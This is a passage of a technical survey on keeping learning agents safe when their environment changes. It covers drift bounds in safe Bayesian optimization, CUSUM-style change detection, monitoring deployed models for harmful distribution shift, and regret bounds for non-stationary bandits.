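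The norm limit B posed a similar problem, and engineers can't easily solve it by trial and error because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, strict safety requirements apply from the first trial. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents a method for estimating the norm from data, with a proof of safety. It treats Lipschitz constants as about equally hard to estimate. A drift bound is a Lipschitz constant in time, and it raises a further difficulty because past data can show how fast a machine has been wearing, but not whether it will wear faster next month.

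Suppose the machine's margin starts at 0.5 and actually falls by 0.04 per step, and the agent takes no further readings. Its certificate starts from the lower bound of 0.46, and the result depends on the drift bound that the user chose:

| Assumed drift per step | Steps the certificate lasts | Of these, steps on which the setting is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 34 |
| 0.02 | 23 | 11 |
| 0.04 (correct) | 11 | 0 |
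| 0.10 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

If the drift estimate is too low, new readings in TVSafeOpt correct the error only slowly. The algorithm keeps the overlap of the old interval, widened by the drift allowance, and the new interval from the Gaussian process. Its lower bound is therefore the higher of the two intervals' lower bounds, and bad readings can't lower it faster than the assumed drift rate. If a part cracks and the margin drops from 0.5 to −0.1, an agent that assumed a drift of at most 0.02 per step keeps the setting certified for another 22 steps, even if every reading in that time is negative. The old and new intervals soon stop overlapping, which is strong evidence that one of the assumptions is false, but the published algorithm has no rule for this case.

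Li and colleagues acknowledge that Lipschitz constants are difficult to estimate, and they offer a version of TVSafeOpt without them. It certifies any setting whose current lower bound is at least zero. To find expanders, it uses the Gaussian process to predict which further settings would qualify after a favourable reading. This version loses the one-step notice and the proof of safety, which relies on the Lipschitz constants. How long a reading counts now depends only on the kernel, so nothing compensates if the user sets τ too long. Li and colleagues also don't specify what should replace the widening of old intervals, which uses L(t). An implementer could drop the old intervals and use only the latest one. The agent would then respond to bad readings as fast as its Gaussian process does, which may be an advantage after a crack.

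Li and colleagues list kernels and length-scales for their simulations but no Lipschitz constants. Their results therefore probably come from this second version, which would explain the unsafe settings in the compressor test. If so, the safety theorem does not cover the version that produced the encouraging figures.

### Extrapolating a trend

A drift bound is based on the worst-case direction of change. If the machine's margin has gone from 0.50 to 0.48 to 0.46, a forecaster would expect 0.44 next. If it had been rising by the same amounts, she would expect it to keep rising. A drift bound shortens the certificate in both cases.

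*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) uses forecasts of this kind to decide whether to replace an existing policy with a new one. The tasks consist of episodes, such as days of insulin treatment, in which each action affects what happens later. The paper first shows that a bound on the environment's drift is of little use here. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of a reward that comes one step later, and let R be the size of the largest possible reward. If the probabilities of moving between states can change by ε from one episode to the next, a policy's performance can change by up to γRε/(1 − γ)², even when the rewards stay the same. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 99 on a scale from −100 to 100.

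They therefore assume that performance itself follows a smooth trend. Their algorithm, SPIN, works as follows:

1. It estimates how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode. To do this, it gives more weight to recorded actions that the candidate would have chosen more often than the policy in use at the time.
2. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to a future episode.
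3. It measures the uncertainty of the forecast by randomly flipping the signs of the curve's errors, which produces many alternative histories, and refitting the curve to each.
4. It adopts the candidate only if the lower bound of its forecast is above the upper bound of the forecast for the existing policy.

SPIN uses one part of the data to find candidate policies and another to test them, because a policy chosen for its good results on some data will look too good on the same data. The test is intended to ensure, with 95 per cent probability, that the new policy will do no worse than the existing one in the future episode. This standard is relative, so if both policies are becoming dangerous, SPIN may correctly choose the less dangerous one without certifying that either is safe.

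Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose user's interests change with the seasons. They compared it with a similar method that tests candidates for safety but assumes a fixed world, and with a version of SPIN without the safety test. The table gives the share of cases in which each method broke the safety requirement.

| | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
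| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes a fixed world | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecasts without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The method that assumes a fixed world did worst when the change was slow. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast change makes the estimates vary more, which widens the confidence intervals, so the method more often keeps the existing policy. Slow change leaves the intervals narrow but centred on the wrong values. An engineer therefore can't dismiss drift just because it is slow.

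SPIN stayed much closer to the 5 per cent target, though it went over at the two higher speeds. Its intervals are exact only in the limit of unlimited data, and it reuses test data from one decision to the next. SPIN also fits trends with periodic curves, which suited the recommender because the user's interests followed a periodic cycle. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, where the trend need not fit such a curve, SPIN still stayed close to the target.

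The method has two limitations that matter for a pessimistic learner. First, the policies that produced the data must have given every action some chance of being chosen, which is unacceptable if some actions could kill a patient. Second, Chandak and colleagues assume that the trend does not break, so they give no guarantee for sudden jumps, such as damage to a robot, or for changes that the agent's own actions cause.

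### Measuring the cause of the change

Sometimes the agent can measure what is causing the change. If a machine vibrates more under a light load than a heavy one, an agent that records the load can identify which of its old readings apply to the current load. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (König, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to tune the controller of a rotating drive, a common component in industrial machines. The agent adjusts three controller parameters and must keep vibration and positioning error within limits.

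Their Gaussian process takes the operating condition, called the context, as an additional input, and its kernel multiplies the similarity of two controllers by the similarity of two contexts. The agent then certifies a controller for a particular load instead of for all loads. The certificate stops applying when the load changes and applies again if the load returns. Separate alarm thresholds for different mammography machines work on the same principle.

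In simulation, König and colleagues doubled the drive's moment of inertia, its resistance to changes in rotation, after 100 trials and restored it 100 trials later. The agent inferred the context from noise in the velocity signal. It broke no limits in ten repetitions, and it immediately found a good controller when the original inertia returned. On a real drive, they increased the friction by wrapping elastic bands around the axis. The agent adapted in about ten trials, again without breaking a limit.

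They then repeated the simulation without giving the agent the context. While the inertia was high, the agent certified aggressive controllers, which were safe because the heavier load damped the vibrations. When the inertia fell, these certificates became stale, but the agent kept using the controllers and broke both limits several times. This is good evidence that the context helps, because the machine and the algorithm were otherwise the same.

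For gradual wear, König and colleagues used time as the context, with a kernel that discounts old data slowly. Even after 300 trials, the standard deviation of a once-certain value grows to only 17 per cent of the prior standard deviation. That was enough to keep the agent within its limits in a simulation where damping increased steadily. When they removed time from the model, the agent began to use settings that were no longer safe.

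An agent that uses context instead of a drift bound can keep old data for as long as the same conditions recur. It can also handle sudden changes if it measures the new condition before it acts. Context would suit the compressor station, where much of the change comes from demand and compressor head. Operators can measure both, but TVSafeOpt received only the date.

But König and colleagues assume that the agent starts with at least one safe controller for every possible condition, though in their experiments a single cautious controller served for all of them. TVSafeOpt needs a safe setting only at the beginning, which is an advantage when time is the context, because every moment is a new condition. König and colleagues also fixed the multiplier of their confidence intervals at 3. In SafeOpt, that choice invalidates the theorem, so their clean safety record is experimental evidence, not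 a proven guarantee. The context also has to include whatever is changing. If a bearing wears out while the agent records only the load, the model treats last year's readings as if they were current, and the old certificate never expires.

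## How can the agent detect that a certified action has become dangerous?

Wear in a bearing may show up in the safety readings even if no sensor measures it, because the machine starts to perform worse than its model predicts. An agent that compares its readings with its predictions can respond to changes that nobody foresaw, without a drift bound or a list of contexts. But it has to tell a change from noise, and until it does, it keeps using an action that may already be unsafe. In statistics, the number of steps between a change and the alarm is called the detection delay.

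### Adding up the evidence

The first methods came from factory quality control. In the 1920s and 1930s, Walter Shewhart proposed raising an alarm as soon as a single reading falls outside fixed limits. This is easy to do, but it ignores earlier readings and can be very slow to detect small changes. E. S. Page later proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings, a method called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum). *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews CUSUM and its modern successors.

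CUSUM compares f₀, the probability distribution of the readings before the change, with f₁, their distribution after it. Each reading x gets a score, log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive if the reading is more likely after the change than before. The agent adds the scores up, but never lets the total fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ))).

It raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b.

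For the machine whose margin drops from 0.5 to −0.1 when a part cracks, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2, a reading of x scores 3 − 15x. A normal reading of 0.5 scores −4.5, so the total stays at zero. A stray reading of 0.1 raises the total to 1.5, and the next normal reading returns it to zero. After the crack, a typical reading of −0.1 scores +4.5, so the total rises to 4.5, 9 and then 13.5. With a threshold of 9.2, the alarm goes off on the third harmful trial. The agent that averaged all its readings needed about 410 such trials to withdraw the certificate, and the one that kept only the last 20 needed 14.

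CUSUM is this fast because its total can't go below zero. Without that floor, 100 normal readings would take the total down to −450, and the agent would need 100 harmful trials to bring it back to zero.

The engineer has to choose f₁ before she knows what will go wrong. If she designs the test for a drop of 0.6, the total tends to rise only when readings average below 0.2, so a drop from 0.5 to 0.3 will hardly ever set off the alarm. If she designs it for a drop of 0.1, the test can detect much smaller changes but takes about seven trials to detect the crack. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) builds CUSUM into a learning agent that isn't given the new average. The agent keeps one total for increases and another for decreases. A decrease in the margin is more urgent for safety, while an increase means that the agent may be giving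 up good options.

### The price of fewer false alarms

A lower threshold gives faster alarms but also more false ones. With a threshold of b, the mean time between false alarms is at least eᵇ steps, so an engineer who accepts one per 10,000 steps can set b to ln 10,000, or 9.2. After the change, the total rises on average by the mean score of a reading. This is the information per observation, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For normally distributed noise and a drop of d standard deviations, it equals d²/2. To first order, therefore,

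detection delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / (d²/2).

| Mean time between false alarms | Drop of 3 standard deviations | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1 | 9 | 37 | 921 |
| 10,000 steps | 2 | 18 | 74 | 1,842 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 3 | 28 | 111 | 2,763 |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer adds only one step to the delay for a large drop, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. Halving the size of the drop quadruples the delay. Halme and Koivunen cite a theorem that no method can have a shorter delay than this formula gives, to first order, when false alarms are rare. In their simulation of a half-standard-deviation shift, CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay of four methods, although the other three were faster when the change came later.

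*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at reading 500, which is invisible in a plot of the readings. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift after 60 readings, which was lucky because the average delay at that threshold is in the hundreds. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but also raised a false alarm at reading 112.

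Drift is harder to detect than an abrupt change because it begins with very small drops. Suppose a setting has a safety margin of 0.1, and the agent uses a CUSUM designed for the true rate of drift. If the margin falls by 0.02 per step, the evidence reaches the alarm threshold of 9.2 after about 18 steps, and the setting has been unsafe for 13 of them. If it falls by 0.002 per step, the alarm takes about 82 steps, 32 of them unsafe. A sudden drop of 0.6 would lead to only two or three unsafe steps before the alarm.

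However, slow drift violates the constraint by less at each step. When the alarm comes, the margin is −0.06 under the slower drift, −0.26 under the faster one and −0.5 after the sudden drop. The total constraint violation is between 1 and 2 in all three cases. Slow drift is therefore the worst case if every unsafe step carries a similar risk, but not if small violations do little damage.

### Event-Triggered SafeOpt

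These calculations apply to an agent that keeps using one setting. An agent that is still exploring rarely measures the same setting twice, so it has to judge each reading against a model's prediction. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2024), in *Event-triggered safe Bayesian optimization on quadcopters*, combined such a test with SafeOpt to tune the controller of a small drone. Each trial is one flight around a course, and performance depends on how close the drone comes to a series of waypoints. Their algorithm needs a fallback, which is an action or controller assumed to be safe whatever has changed. It works as follows:

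1. The agent flies one round with the fallback controller and sets its safety limit somewhat below the result.
2. It explores with a version of SafeOpt for a fixed number of rounds, then uses the controller in the safe set with the best predicted performance.
3. After every round, it compares the measured performance J with the prediction μ(x) of its Gaussian process. It raises an alarm if |J − μ(x)| > a·σ(x) + w, where σ(x) is the model's uncertainty about that controller, w is an allowance for noise, and both a and w grow slowly with the number of rounds since the last reset.
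4. After an alarm, it returns to the fallback and discards all its data except the reading that caused the alarm. It then measures the fallback again, sets a new safety limit and restarts its exploration.

The threshold widens with σ(x) because a surprising result is weaker evidence of change where the model's predictions are uncertain. An unusually bad round suggests that something has changed if the agent has flown that controller 20 times, but it may only reflect a poor prediction if the agent has never flown anything similar. SafeOpt is designed to try the controllers with the most uncertain predictions, so the test is least sensitive while the agent explores. Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the threshold is much smaller once exploration ends.

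They also found the theoretical threshold too high in practice, so they multiplied its first term by 3/4 and its second by 1/4. In the machine example, with 100 readings, a 10 per cent allowance for false alarms and a standard choice of constants, the theoretical threshold is about 1.1, nearly twice the drop caused by the crack. The reduced threshold is 0.33. The first reading after the crack would exceed it about nine times in ten, but ordinary noise would also exceed it about once every ten steps. The theorem that limits false alarms also no longer applies. This was not a problem in the drone experiments, which lasted at most 60 rounds. When a new flight path barely affected performance, the agent did not reset.

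This test, like Shewhart's method, uses one reading at a time. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given rate of false alarms, Shewhart's method has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. That suits a drone, which may not survive many bad flights. It is less suitable for drift, where no single reading is far from the prediction and the model gradually adjusts to the decline.

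In the most dangerous experiment, Holzapfel and colleagues weakened the part of the drone's control system that corrects its tilt. They compared their method with ordinary SafeOpt, which stopped exploring after a fixed number of rounds, and with a version that never stopped.

| | Crashes in simulation | Crashes on the real drone |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, unlimited exploration | 50 of 50 runs | 2 of 10 runs |
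| SafeOpt, limited exploration | none | 2 of 10 runs |
| Event-Triggered SafeOpt | none | none in 10 runs |

The simulation is strong evidence that exploring with a stale safe set is dangerous. The limited version had already chosen its controller before the change, and that controller survived in every run. The hardware results are weaker evidence for the new method, because a method that crashes in 20 per cent of runs would have about an 11 per cent chance of completing ten runs without a crash. On the real drone, conditions carried over from one round to the next, which may explain why even the limited version crashed.

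Holzapfel and colleagues prove that their method remains safe across changes, but the proof depends on two strong assumptions. First, the fallback and controllers close to it must be safe under all conditions that can occur. Second, the agent must detect every change that matters for performance, and the controller in use when a change happens must not cause a crash under the new conditions. They also assume a minimum time between changes. The world is fixed between changes, so SafeOpt's theorem applies and the proof is only a few lines long.

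The guarantee therefore assumes that the agent detects the change and survives the first step after it. An engineer can't infer either from the theorem, so she has to establish both for her own machine. If the agent might not survive that step, Holzapfel and colleagues suggest adding a crash-prevention method.

### Alarms only for harmful changes

The drone's test measures the size of a surprise but not its direction, so a sudden improvement would also send the agent back to its fallback. Many changes in the world do no harm at all, and the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas is designed to ignore them. It compares two hypotheses about the model's risk, which is its expected loss, such as the share of cases it gets wrong:

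- H₀: the risk in use is at most the original risk plus a tolerance ε.
- H₁: the risk in use is higher than that.

The test computes an upper confidence bound on the original risk from a fixed set of past cases, and updates a lower confidence bound on the current risk with each new case. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than ε. If H₀ is true, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ. CUSUM, by contrast, will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

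Like SafeOpt's intervals, the lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas continuously checked an ordinary bound with a 10 per cent error rate, and its false-alarm rate soon exceeded 10 per cent.

In experiments with altered images, how bad a change looked was a poor guide to the harm it did. Moving handwritten digits within the frame looks harmless to a person, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy more than blurring them or drawing a zigzag over them. Adding fog to photographs did consistent harm only when the fog was thickest.

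If conditions keep changing, the test tracks the running risk, which is the average since monitoring began, so old data is again a problem. Suppose a model makes errors in 5 per cent of its first 1,000 cases and the limit is 10 per cent. If its error rate then jumps to 30 per cent, the running risk takes another 250 cases to reach the limit. If the jump comes after 10,000 cases instead, it takes 2,500. Until then H₀ is still true, so even a perfect test would not raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. The newer tests assess recent evidence without the older data, but this approach limits only how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

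*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current risk instead. Its method resembles repeatedly betting that the model's error rate is above its limit. With a limit of 10 per cent and a fixed stake, the bettor's money might be multiplied by 1.9 after each error and by 0.9 after each correct decision. At an error rate of exactly 10 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. The chance that the money ever grows tenfold is then at most one in ten, so a tenfold gain can serve as an alarm with δ = 0.1.

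If the error rate is 50 per cent from the start, the alarm comes after about 9 cases. But if the model first makes 100 correct decisions, the bettor loses nearly everything, and the alarm comes about 48 cases after the error rate rises to 50 per cent. Timans and colleagues adjust the stake as results come in, but their approximate formula still gives a longer delay when the change comes later. They recommend using only recent data to shorten the delay, though this causes more false alarms. On satellite images of changing land use, their test had the shortest delays of the methods that controlled false alarms.

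All these tests require knowing which decisions were wrong. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replaced the missing outcomes with a second model that flags cases where the first is likely to make large errors. Their alarm responds to a rise in the share of flagged cases. The limit on false alarms holds only if the second model does not, on average, wrongly flag more cases after deployment than before. They don't claim that this condition always holds, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

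They tested the method on US census data by training models to predict incomes in one state and then applying them to other states and years. It detected 48 per cent of the harmful changes, compared with 1 per cent for a simpler method that tracked the average predicted error. The second model receives only the inputs, so it can't detect a change that leaves the inputs the same but alters the correct answers, such as a new disease that causes the same symptoms as an old one.

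Knowing even a few true outcomes helps considerably. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines them with many outcomes guessed by another model, and uses the true ones to correct the bias in the guesses. Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 8 per cent overall. On the cases with known outcomes, they imply 7 per cent, but the true rate is 10. The method can add the missing 3 percentage points to the overall figure and estimate 11 per cent. The correction works on average however poor the guesses are, so the limit on false alarms needs no assumption about their quality, although better guesses give faster alarms.

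| Method and task | Outcomes used per step | Change or crossing of the limit | Average alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoukou and colleagues, incomes | none | step 3,300 (change) | step 3,727 |
| True outcomes only, images | 1 true | step 600 (crossing) | about step 800 |
| Zhang, Cai and colleagues, images | 1 true, 15 guessed | step 600 (crossing) | about step 760 |
| True outcomes only, language model | 1 true | step 280 (crossing) | about step 530 |
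| Zhang, Cai and colleagues, language model | 1 true, 15 guessed | step 280 (crossing) | about step 500 |

The guessed outcomes shortened the delay by about 20 per cent for images and 12 per cent for the language model. The delays were still long, even though Zhang, Cai and colleagues allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm. They measured the delays from the step at which the running risk crossed its limit, but the harder questions that caused the language model's errors had started at step 200, about 300 steps before the alarm. That may be acceptable for a system that answers quiz questions, where a person can correct mistakes later, but not for a drone.

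### When one failure is fatal

An alarm can only prevent harmful trials that come after the one that set it off. Suppose each trial after a change has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the machine. The risk of losing the machine before the alarm is 2 per cent with a delay of 2 steps and 52 per cent with a delay of 74 steps. For the agent that averaged all its readings, which took 410 steps to detect the change, the risk is 98 per cent. Faster detection greatly reduces this risk, but if the first trial is certain to destroy the machine, no test that relies on readings taken after the change can prevent the loss.

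Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM for harm that grows by a factor of β with each step of delay. It adds log β to every score, which raises the alarm sooner. If the test is set to detect a drop of half a standard deviation, a normal reading scores −0.125 on average before log β is added. When β is greater than about 1.13, log β outweighs this, and the total tends to rise even when nothing has changed. The test then behaves like a timer, because harm would grow faster than evidence can accumulate, and an expiry date makes more sense than an alarm.

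To detect a change before the first failure, the agent needs a measurement that worsens before harm occurs. A sensor that reports only "jammed" or "not jammed" gives no warning, but one that measures the margin may. If a setting starts with a margin of 0.5 and loses 0.02 per step, the CUSUM designed for this drift raises its alarm after about 18 steps, when the margin is still 0.14. A wide margin can also help with abrupt changes. A drop of 0.6 from a margin of 0.9 leaves 0.3, so the readings that reveal the crack do no harm. But to keep a wide margin, the agent has to avoid settings closer to the limit, even though they may perform better.

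Holzapfel and colleagues similarly set the drone's safety limit above the level at which it crashes, so a flight can fall below the limit without destroying anything. The wider the gap between the two levels, the more changes the agent can survive long enough to detect. But a wider gap also rules out more controllers, and a large enough change can still cross it in a single flight.

Some warnings come from the agent's surroundings rather than its performance. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) gives the example of a medical study that moves from one hospital to another halfway through. The new patients' ages can reveal the change before any treatment has gone wrong, and the researchers can then give more weight to past patients who resemble the new ones. According to the paper, the agent has to know or detect what kind of change it faces, which is often possible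 when the change shows in the inputs. But if patients of the same age now respond differently to the treatment, their ages won't reveal the change.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets safety constraints according to a forecast of the coming conditions. A robot that forecasts ice could slow down before its wheels slip. This can prevent the first failure, which an alarm based on slipping can't do. However, the forecast must include the relevant condition and arrive early enough for the agent to act. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that temporary violations may occur whenever the environment changes faster than the agent can adapt. For example, a robot that needs ten metres to slow down can't do so in time if its sensor detects ice only five metres ahead.

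## What does a cautious agent fail to see?

A change detector needs data, and an agent gets most of its data from the actions it takes. A pessimistic learner avoids many actions, so it can miss important changes however good its detector is.

### Two worlds with the same data

The factory machine has two speeds. The slow speed yields 5 units an hour. The fast speed jams the machine, so a pessimistic agent never uses it. One night a mechanic replaces a worn guide rail, and from then on the fast speed would safely yield 8 units an hour.

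In a second, imaginary world, the mechanic never came. The slow speed works the same in both worlds, so any sequence of readings is as likely in one as in the other. A detector is a rule that turns readings into alarms, so it raises an alarm equally often in both. A detector that never raises a false alarm therefore never detects the repair either. A longer record or a faster computer wouldn't help. This holds as long as the agent never tries the fast speed and nothing else it observes depends on the guide rail.

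An agent that occasionally tries the fast speed does get some evidence. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) uses the fact that the total information separating two worlds that differ only in the results of the fast speed is the information per trial multiplied by the expected number of trials, which is zero if the agent never tries it. A CUSUM test needs about 18 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so an agent that tries the fast speed once every 100 steps needs about 1,800 steps.

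Even in a world that never changes, an agent can get stuck for the same reason. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, studied an agent that always takes the option that looks best and never experiments. They call an alternative world a decoy if its best option has the same average reward in the true world but is inferior there. If a decoy exists and the agent starts with one reading of each option, it has some chance of choosing the inferior option forever. Without a decoy, its regret grows only with the logarithm of time. For example, if the agent knows that the average rewards of two options add up to 1, it can infer from a long series of readings averaging 0.4 from one that the other gives 0.6.

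Pessimism doesn't stop agents from settling on a worse option. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models a series of agents who each choose between two options after seeing all earlier results. Sometimes nearly all of them choose the worse one. This is about as likely when the agents are pessimists, whatever their degree of pessimism, as when they simply trust the average of past results.

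### Changes for the worse and for the better

An agent that keeps taking a certified action will eventually notice if the action becomes dangerous, though perhaps only after some harmful trials. But the agent doesn't take forbidden actions, so it gets no evidence when one becomes safe. Its safety record stays perfect while it loses 3 units an hour for as long as the machine runs. That loss counts as regret, but the agent can't calculate it without knowing what the fast speed would have yielded.

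A cautious agent can fail to notice when a certified action it rarely uses becomes unsafe. It may find out only through a harmful trial months later, unless the certificate has expired or the agent has seen warning signs when using a similar action.

The direction of change also matters for optimists. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) studies options whose rewards can only fall. For each option, the algorithm averages the last reading, the last two, the last three and so on, and adds an allowance for noise to each average. Because the reward can't rise, each result is an upper bound on the next reward, and the algorithm uses the lowest. Once an option's upper bound is below what the agent gets elsewhere, the agent has no reason to test that option again. This approach fails when rewards can rise, because an old upper bound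 may then be too low.

If safety margins could only rise, a pessimist's old lower bounds would all remain valid, and SafeOpt would be right never to withdraw a certificate. But a machine's margins fall as it wears out, so a pessimist's reasons for accepting an option go out of date, even though an optimist's reasons for rejecting one stay valid.

### Ageing data pushes the two learners apart

Suppose an agent runs a machine and, as in SafeOpt, the same quantity serves as reward and safety margin. The agent widens old confidence intervals to allow for drift, as TVSafeOpt does. At the machine's usual setting, it takes enough readings to keep the interval at 0.46 to 0.54. Another setting has an estimate of 0.4 and an interval of 0.36 to 0.44, which the agent widens by 0.02 at each end for every step without a new reading.

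| Steps since the last reading | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 18 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 30 | −0.24 | 1.04 |

An optimist compares upper bounds. After about five steps, the neglected setting looks as good as the current one, so the optimist tests it again and its interval shrinks. A pessimist compares lower bounds, and the neglected setting looks worse at every step. After 18 steps, the setting's certificate lapses and the pessimist can no longer try it, so its interval keeps widening and it stays out of the safe set unless readings from a similar setting certify it again.

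Discarding old data has the same two effects. Garivier and Moulines analysed an optimistic algorithm that uses only a recent window of readings. If an option has no readings in the window, its upper bound is unlimited and the algorithm tries it. A pessimistic algorithm can't certify an option without readings, so it avoids it.

Like SafeOpt, TVSafeOpt prioritizes measuring certified settings that have wide intervals, so it may well re-test the neglected setting within the 18 steps. If it doesn't, the setting drops out of the safe set and this priority no longer applies to it.

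### Forced exploration

Researchers have studied the problem of neglected options mainly in multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. The standard version has no safety limits, so a bad choice only reduces the agent's reward.

Optimism alone is not enough, because standard optimistic algorithms are designed for a fixed world. While an option goes untried, its interval widens only with the logarithm of time, so the algorithms re-test it less and less often. Garivier and Moulines simulated 10,000 rounds with three options that gave a reward with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. At round 3,000 the third option's probability rose to 0.9, and at round 5,000 it fell back to 0.4. The standard algorithm detected the rise quickly because it had few readings of the third option, so that option's interval was still wide.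 After the fall, the algorithm took a very long time to return to the first option. Versions that discounted or dropped old readings adapted much faster.

Change-detecting algorithms usually add forced exploration, sometimes testing options that look inferior. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* gives each option its own CUSUM detector, which receives a reading only when the agent picks that option. The agent picks an option at random on a fraction α of its steps so that every detector gets readings. With ten options and α = 0.1, each option gets a forced trial about once every 100 steps. If CUSUM needs three readings to detect a change, it takes about 300 steps to detect one in an otherwise unused option. Doubling α halves this delay but doubles the number of forced trials.

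How often an agent should try each option depends on how often the world changes. According to *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019), an agent with A options, T rounds and Υ changes should try each option about once every √(AT/Υ) rounds, ignoring constant factors. For ten options, 10,000 rounds and four changes, that is about once every 158 rounds.

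Agents seldom know the number of changes in advance, so researchers have looked for schedules that don't require it. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) starts with frequent forced tests and lets the gaps between them grow with the square root of the time since the last alarm. Each new alarm restarts the schedule. AdSwitch, an algorithm that Besson and colleagues describe, randomly picks a size of change to look for, favouring large ones, and then tries an option enough times in a row to detect a change of that size. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the change's size, so small changes need many more.

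An agent may not have to test every option. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts forced tests to a small set chosen so that any relevant change should show up in at least one of them. If a website displays 10 of 100 films at a time and records the response to each, ten pages can cover them all. In the paper's experiments, this approach outperformed earlier methods in nine types of bandit problem. Letting the algorithm learn which options to test, instead of going through them in turn, improved performance further and shortened the detection delay.

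These methods all assume that the agent can survive any trial. If one of ten options wrecks the machine, an agent forced to try each option about once every 100 steps will destroy the machine after 100 steps on average. Forced exploration solves the two-worlds problem by making the agent try options that could be disastrous, which a pessimistic learner must avoid.

### How much must an agent lose?

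Even without safety limits, there is no cheap way to watch every option. Garivier and Moulines prove that if an agent has low regret in a fixed world, it must have high regret in some changing one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Low regret in a fixed world means that the agent rarely tries inferior options.
2. If the T rounds are divided into equal periods, there must be some in which the agent hardly tries a particular inferior option at all.
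3. Suppose this option becomes the best one during just such a period and then returns to its old value.
4. The agent's data are then almost the same as in the fixed world, so it misses most of the opportunity.

Let R be the agent's expected regret over T steps in the fixed world. In some changing world, its regret is at least C·T/R, where C depends on the reward distributions. With T = 10,000 and C = 1, an agent with a regret of 10 in the fixed world has a regret of at least 1,000 in some changing world. No agent can guarantee a regret below √(CT), which is 100 here, in both the fixed world and the changing ones. The theorem applies only if the agent tries the option a minimum number of times, but an agent that never tries it does even worse, because if the option becomes the best and stays that way, the agent loses the difference in reward at every remaining step.

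Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, allow any pattern of change within a variation budget V. They prove that for any agent with K options, some such pattern makes its regret over T rounds at least a constant times (KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

The exponents can be derived by dividing the T rounds into batches of m. In each batch, one randomly chosen option is better than the others by ε. If ε is about 1/√m, the agent can't reliably identify the better option before the batch ends and the search starts again, so it loses about ε per round. Changes across the T/m batches use up about εT/m of the budget. Setting this equal to V gives m = (T/V)^(2/3) and a total loss of about V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), leaving out constants and the number of options.

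| Rounds | Variation budget | Batch length | Advantage of the best option | Total loss | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 25 | 0.20 | 200 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 100,000 | 0.10 |

With a fixed budget, the loss per round falls the longer the agent runs. But if the total change grows in proportion to time, as in the first and last rows, the loss per round stays the same. Besbes and colleagues also give an algorithm whose loss matches their lower bound apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of options, so the bound is close to the best possible.

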